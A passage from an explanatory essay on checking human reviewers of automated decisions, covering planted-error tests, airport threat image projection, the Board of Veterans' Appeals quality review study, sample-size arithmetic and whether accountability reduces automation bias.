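1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

so the true rate is probably between 50% and 80%. To narrow the margin to five points either way, the office would need about 350 planted errors.

Forty planted errors split among ten reviewers is four each, too few to show much about any one person. A reviewer who detects 65% of errors on average will catch all four about 18% of the time, and two or fewer about 44% of the time. A manager who praised reviewers for catching four and warned those who caught two would mostly be responding to luck.

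Rubber-stamping is much easier to expose. If a doctor who signs denials in batches catches none of ten planted errors, she almost certainly catches fewer than 30% of errors overall. An employer that had to show its reviews were real could also offer results from such tests as evidence, alongside records of its reviewers' time and authority.

The office can use the 65% to estimate how many genuine errors its reviewers missed. If they corrected 130 genuine errors in the same period, there were probably about 200 in total, and they missed about 70. Given the margin of error, the number missed could be from about 30 to 130. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the genuine ones, which is probably optimistic, given the airport data.

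A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40, so the office also has to add some recommendations it knows are correct and count how many of them she rejects. Airports can't easily do this if they only insert images of single weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser and colleagues note that a system that shows stored images of whole bags can do it, because some of those bags can be harmless.

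### Recognisable plants, harm to applicants and staff trust

Planted errors stop working as a test if staff can recognise them as planted. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners pictures from a real airport. About one projected image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made weapons easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without this effect, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

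Reviewers could recognize test cases more easily when they are written. An invented claimant may have no earlier correspondence, and a clerk may remember a real case that is reused soon after it closed. Copies of old files from another office, with the names and dates changed, would be harder to spot. The planted errors should be ones that appeals or audits have uncovered, and the office should keep adding new kinds. Becker's results suggest that reviewers tested only on wrong dates will get better at finding those but not at noticing missing evidence.

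Airports can add a fictional gun to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag because the software can remove it a second later. Changing the recommendation in a live benefits case is riskier, because a claimant could lose her income if the reviewer missed the error and the letter went out. An office can avoid this risk by planting errors in copies of closed cases, provided the software never sends letters about them. The tests still take some of the reviewers' time away from genuine applicants. Checking 40 planted errors for ten minutes each takes almost seven hours. In the invented office with a 5% error rate, reviewers who spent those hours on 40 genuine cases would have caught one or two errors.

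The office also has to decide when to tell reviewers that a case was a test. In the mammography study, radiologists learned at once when they had detected a planted cancer, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). Quick feedback prevents pointless follow-up work, and Becker and colleagues recommend it, particularly after a miss. But giving feedback after every genuine case could do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search made people even more inclined to report that nothing was there, presumably because it kept confirming how rare targets were.

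Immediate feedback has another drawback. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item is not a projected one may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a genuine error could dismiss it when she learns that it wasn't planted. The software could avoid this by not telling her until she has finished the case.

Staff could easily feel that secret tests are meant to trap them. The screeners in Buser's study knew that the software was monitoring them, and an office could likewise tell reviewers that it plants errors without saying which cases contain them. It could publish results for the whole team and, until each person has reviewed a few hundred planted errors, use individual scores only to offer training. Reviewers who expect punishment for a single miss have good reason to warn each other about suspected tests or to reject anything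 that looks odd.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from American veterans who were refused benefits such as disability compensation. In the early 2000s it began sending a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft rulings to a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases a higher court sent back.

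*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the Board's review of draft rulings worked. The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed ones should have been alike at the start. If the attorneys' memos corrected important errors, courts should later have reversed fewer of the reviewed rulings. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, although they had enough cases for precise estimates.

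Ho and colleagues attribute this to how the Board designed the programme. The Board used the reviews to calculate its accuracy rate, so each error the attorneys recorded made it look worse, and scoring well conflicted with finding and correcting mistakes. The Board continued to report 94% accuracy even after raising its output to 85,000 cases in a year, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). David Ames, a co-author and former chief of the quality review office, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

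A 94% accuracy rate implies that the attorneys objected to roughly six drafts in 100. Even if judges corrected all six, the other 94 would go out unchanged, including any with errors that the attorneys had overlooked or decided not to count. This limits how much the programme could have reduced reversals, however good the memos were.

The comparison might miss a benefit shared by reviewed and unreviewed cases, because judges may have written every ruling more carefully knowing that the attorneys might select it. But the programme raised objections so rarely that judges had little reason to fear it. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, conclude in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and gave Congress no meaningful measure of performance.

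*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a related article by the team, draws on interviews with senior officials and internal documents from three federal agencies. It found that the agencies were deeply unclear about what they wanted quality assurance to achieve. Finding more errors is useful when the aim is to catch mistakes, but an agency that has to report the results to Congress would prefer to find fewer. An agency could reduce this conflict by having an outside body choose the sample, define what counts as an error and publish the error rate.

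The Board still checks a random sample of drafts every month. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that the Board checks these drafts for certain types of error, which it defines itself. The Board also monitors the outcomes of veterans' appeals to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. But it had not fully assessed the causes of common errors, even though finding those causes is one of the main reasons to check a sample.

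### How many decisions to check

Random checks of decisions follow the same formula as comprehension audits, which has a simple shortcut when errors are rare. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a kind that affects a share p of decisions, an office needs n checks, where

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Reviewers need to check about 300 random decisions to be fairly sure of finding an error that occurs in 1% of them. If they check 300 and find no such error, it probably occurs in less than 1% of decisions.

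The table shows the rule applied to the invented office, assuming that a reviewer always recognises the error in a ten-minute check. The office decides 18,000 cases a week and has 300 hours for reviewing.

| Frequency of the error | Checks needed | Hours | Wrong decisions in the week | Expected number found | Left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 10 | 900 | 3 | 897 |
| 1% | 300 | 50 | 180 | 3 | 177 |
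| 0.1% | 3,000 | 500 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

The number of checks needed depends on how rare the error is, and hardly at all on the size of the queue. An agency with 18 million decisions could find an error that occurs in 1% of them with the same 300 checks. To find an error that occurs in 0.1% of decisions, this office would need more hours than it has in a week, so it would have to spread the sample over two weeks or more.

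Checkers who catch 65% of errors, as in the example with 40 planted errors, need about 460 checks instead of 300. An office that runs both tests can therefore use the detection rate from the planted errors to set the size of its random sample. In the random sample, checkers can also find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Finding three errors helps three people directly. The other 177 benefit only if the office works out what the three errors have in common. For example, the AI might have counted all three claimants' foreign earnings twice. The office could then search its records for foreign earnings and correct every affected case, including those from earlier weeks. If the three errors have nothing in common, the office learns roughly how often its decisions are wrong but can't find the other people without checking every file.

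A sample of all decisions can also miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the AI gets half of the claims from people with a foreign employer wrong, and these claims make up 0.2% of the queue. These errors would affect 0.1% of all decisions, so the office would need 3,000 random checks to be fairly sure of finding at least one. If it suspected a problem with foreign employers, it could sample only those files, and five checks would give it a 97% chance of finding an error.

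At 85,000 rulings a year, the Board's 5% sample would contain 4,250. That is enough to reveal any error that affects at least one ruling in about 1,400, provided the attorneys recognise it and someone wants to find it. But even flawless reviews of that sample would leave 95% of the Board's flawed rulings uncorrected.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Both affect experts as well as beginners. These findings are a problem for rules like Article 14 of the AI Act, which rely partly on overseers being aware of automation bias.

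Making people answer for their decisions looks more promising. In the 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable showed less automation bias, and Marcoccia's participants relied somewhat less on wrong advice when they were paid for accuracy. Accountability probably makes people try harder, but it may not stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones. In a study that Becker and colleagues describe, people detected targets better overall when they were filmed searching, but they still missed more when targets were rare. These were all experiments, and over months or years reviewers may get used to being accountable, much as they do to a reliable machine.

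The effect also depends on what people are accountable for. The Board was accountable for an accuracy rate and produced a good one. Robodebt's targets and Cigna's monthly scorecards measured volume. An insurer could plant errors in the cases its doctors review and record on the scorecard how many each doctor catches. At five minutes per case, ten planted errors a month would take each doctor 50 minutes. Ten is too few to rank the doctors, but enough to identify any who approved everything without reading it.
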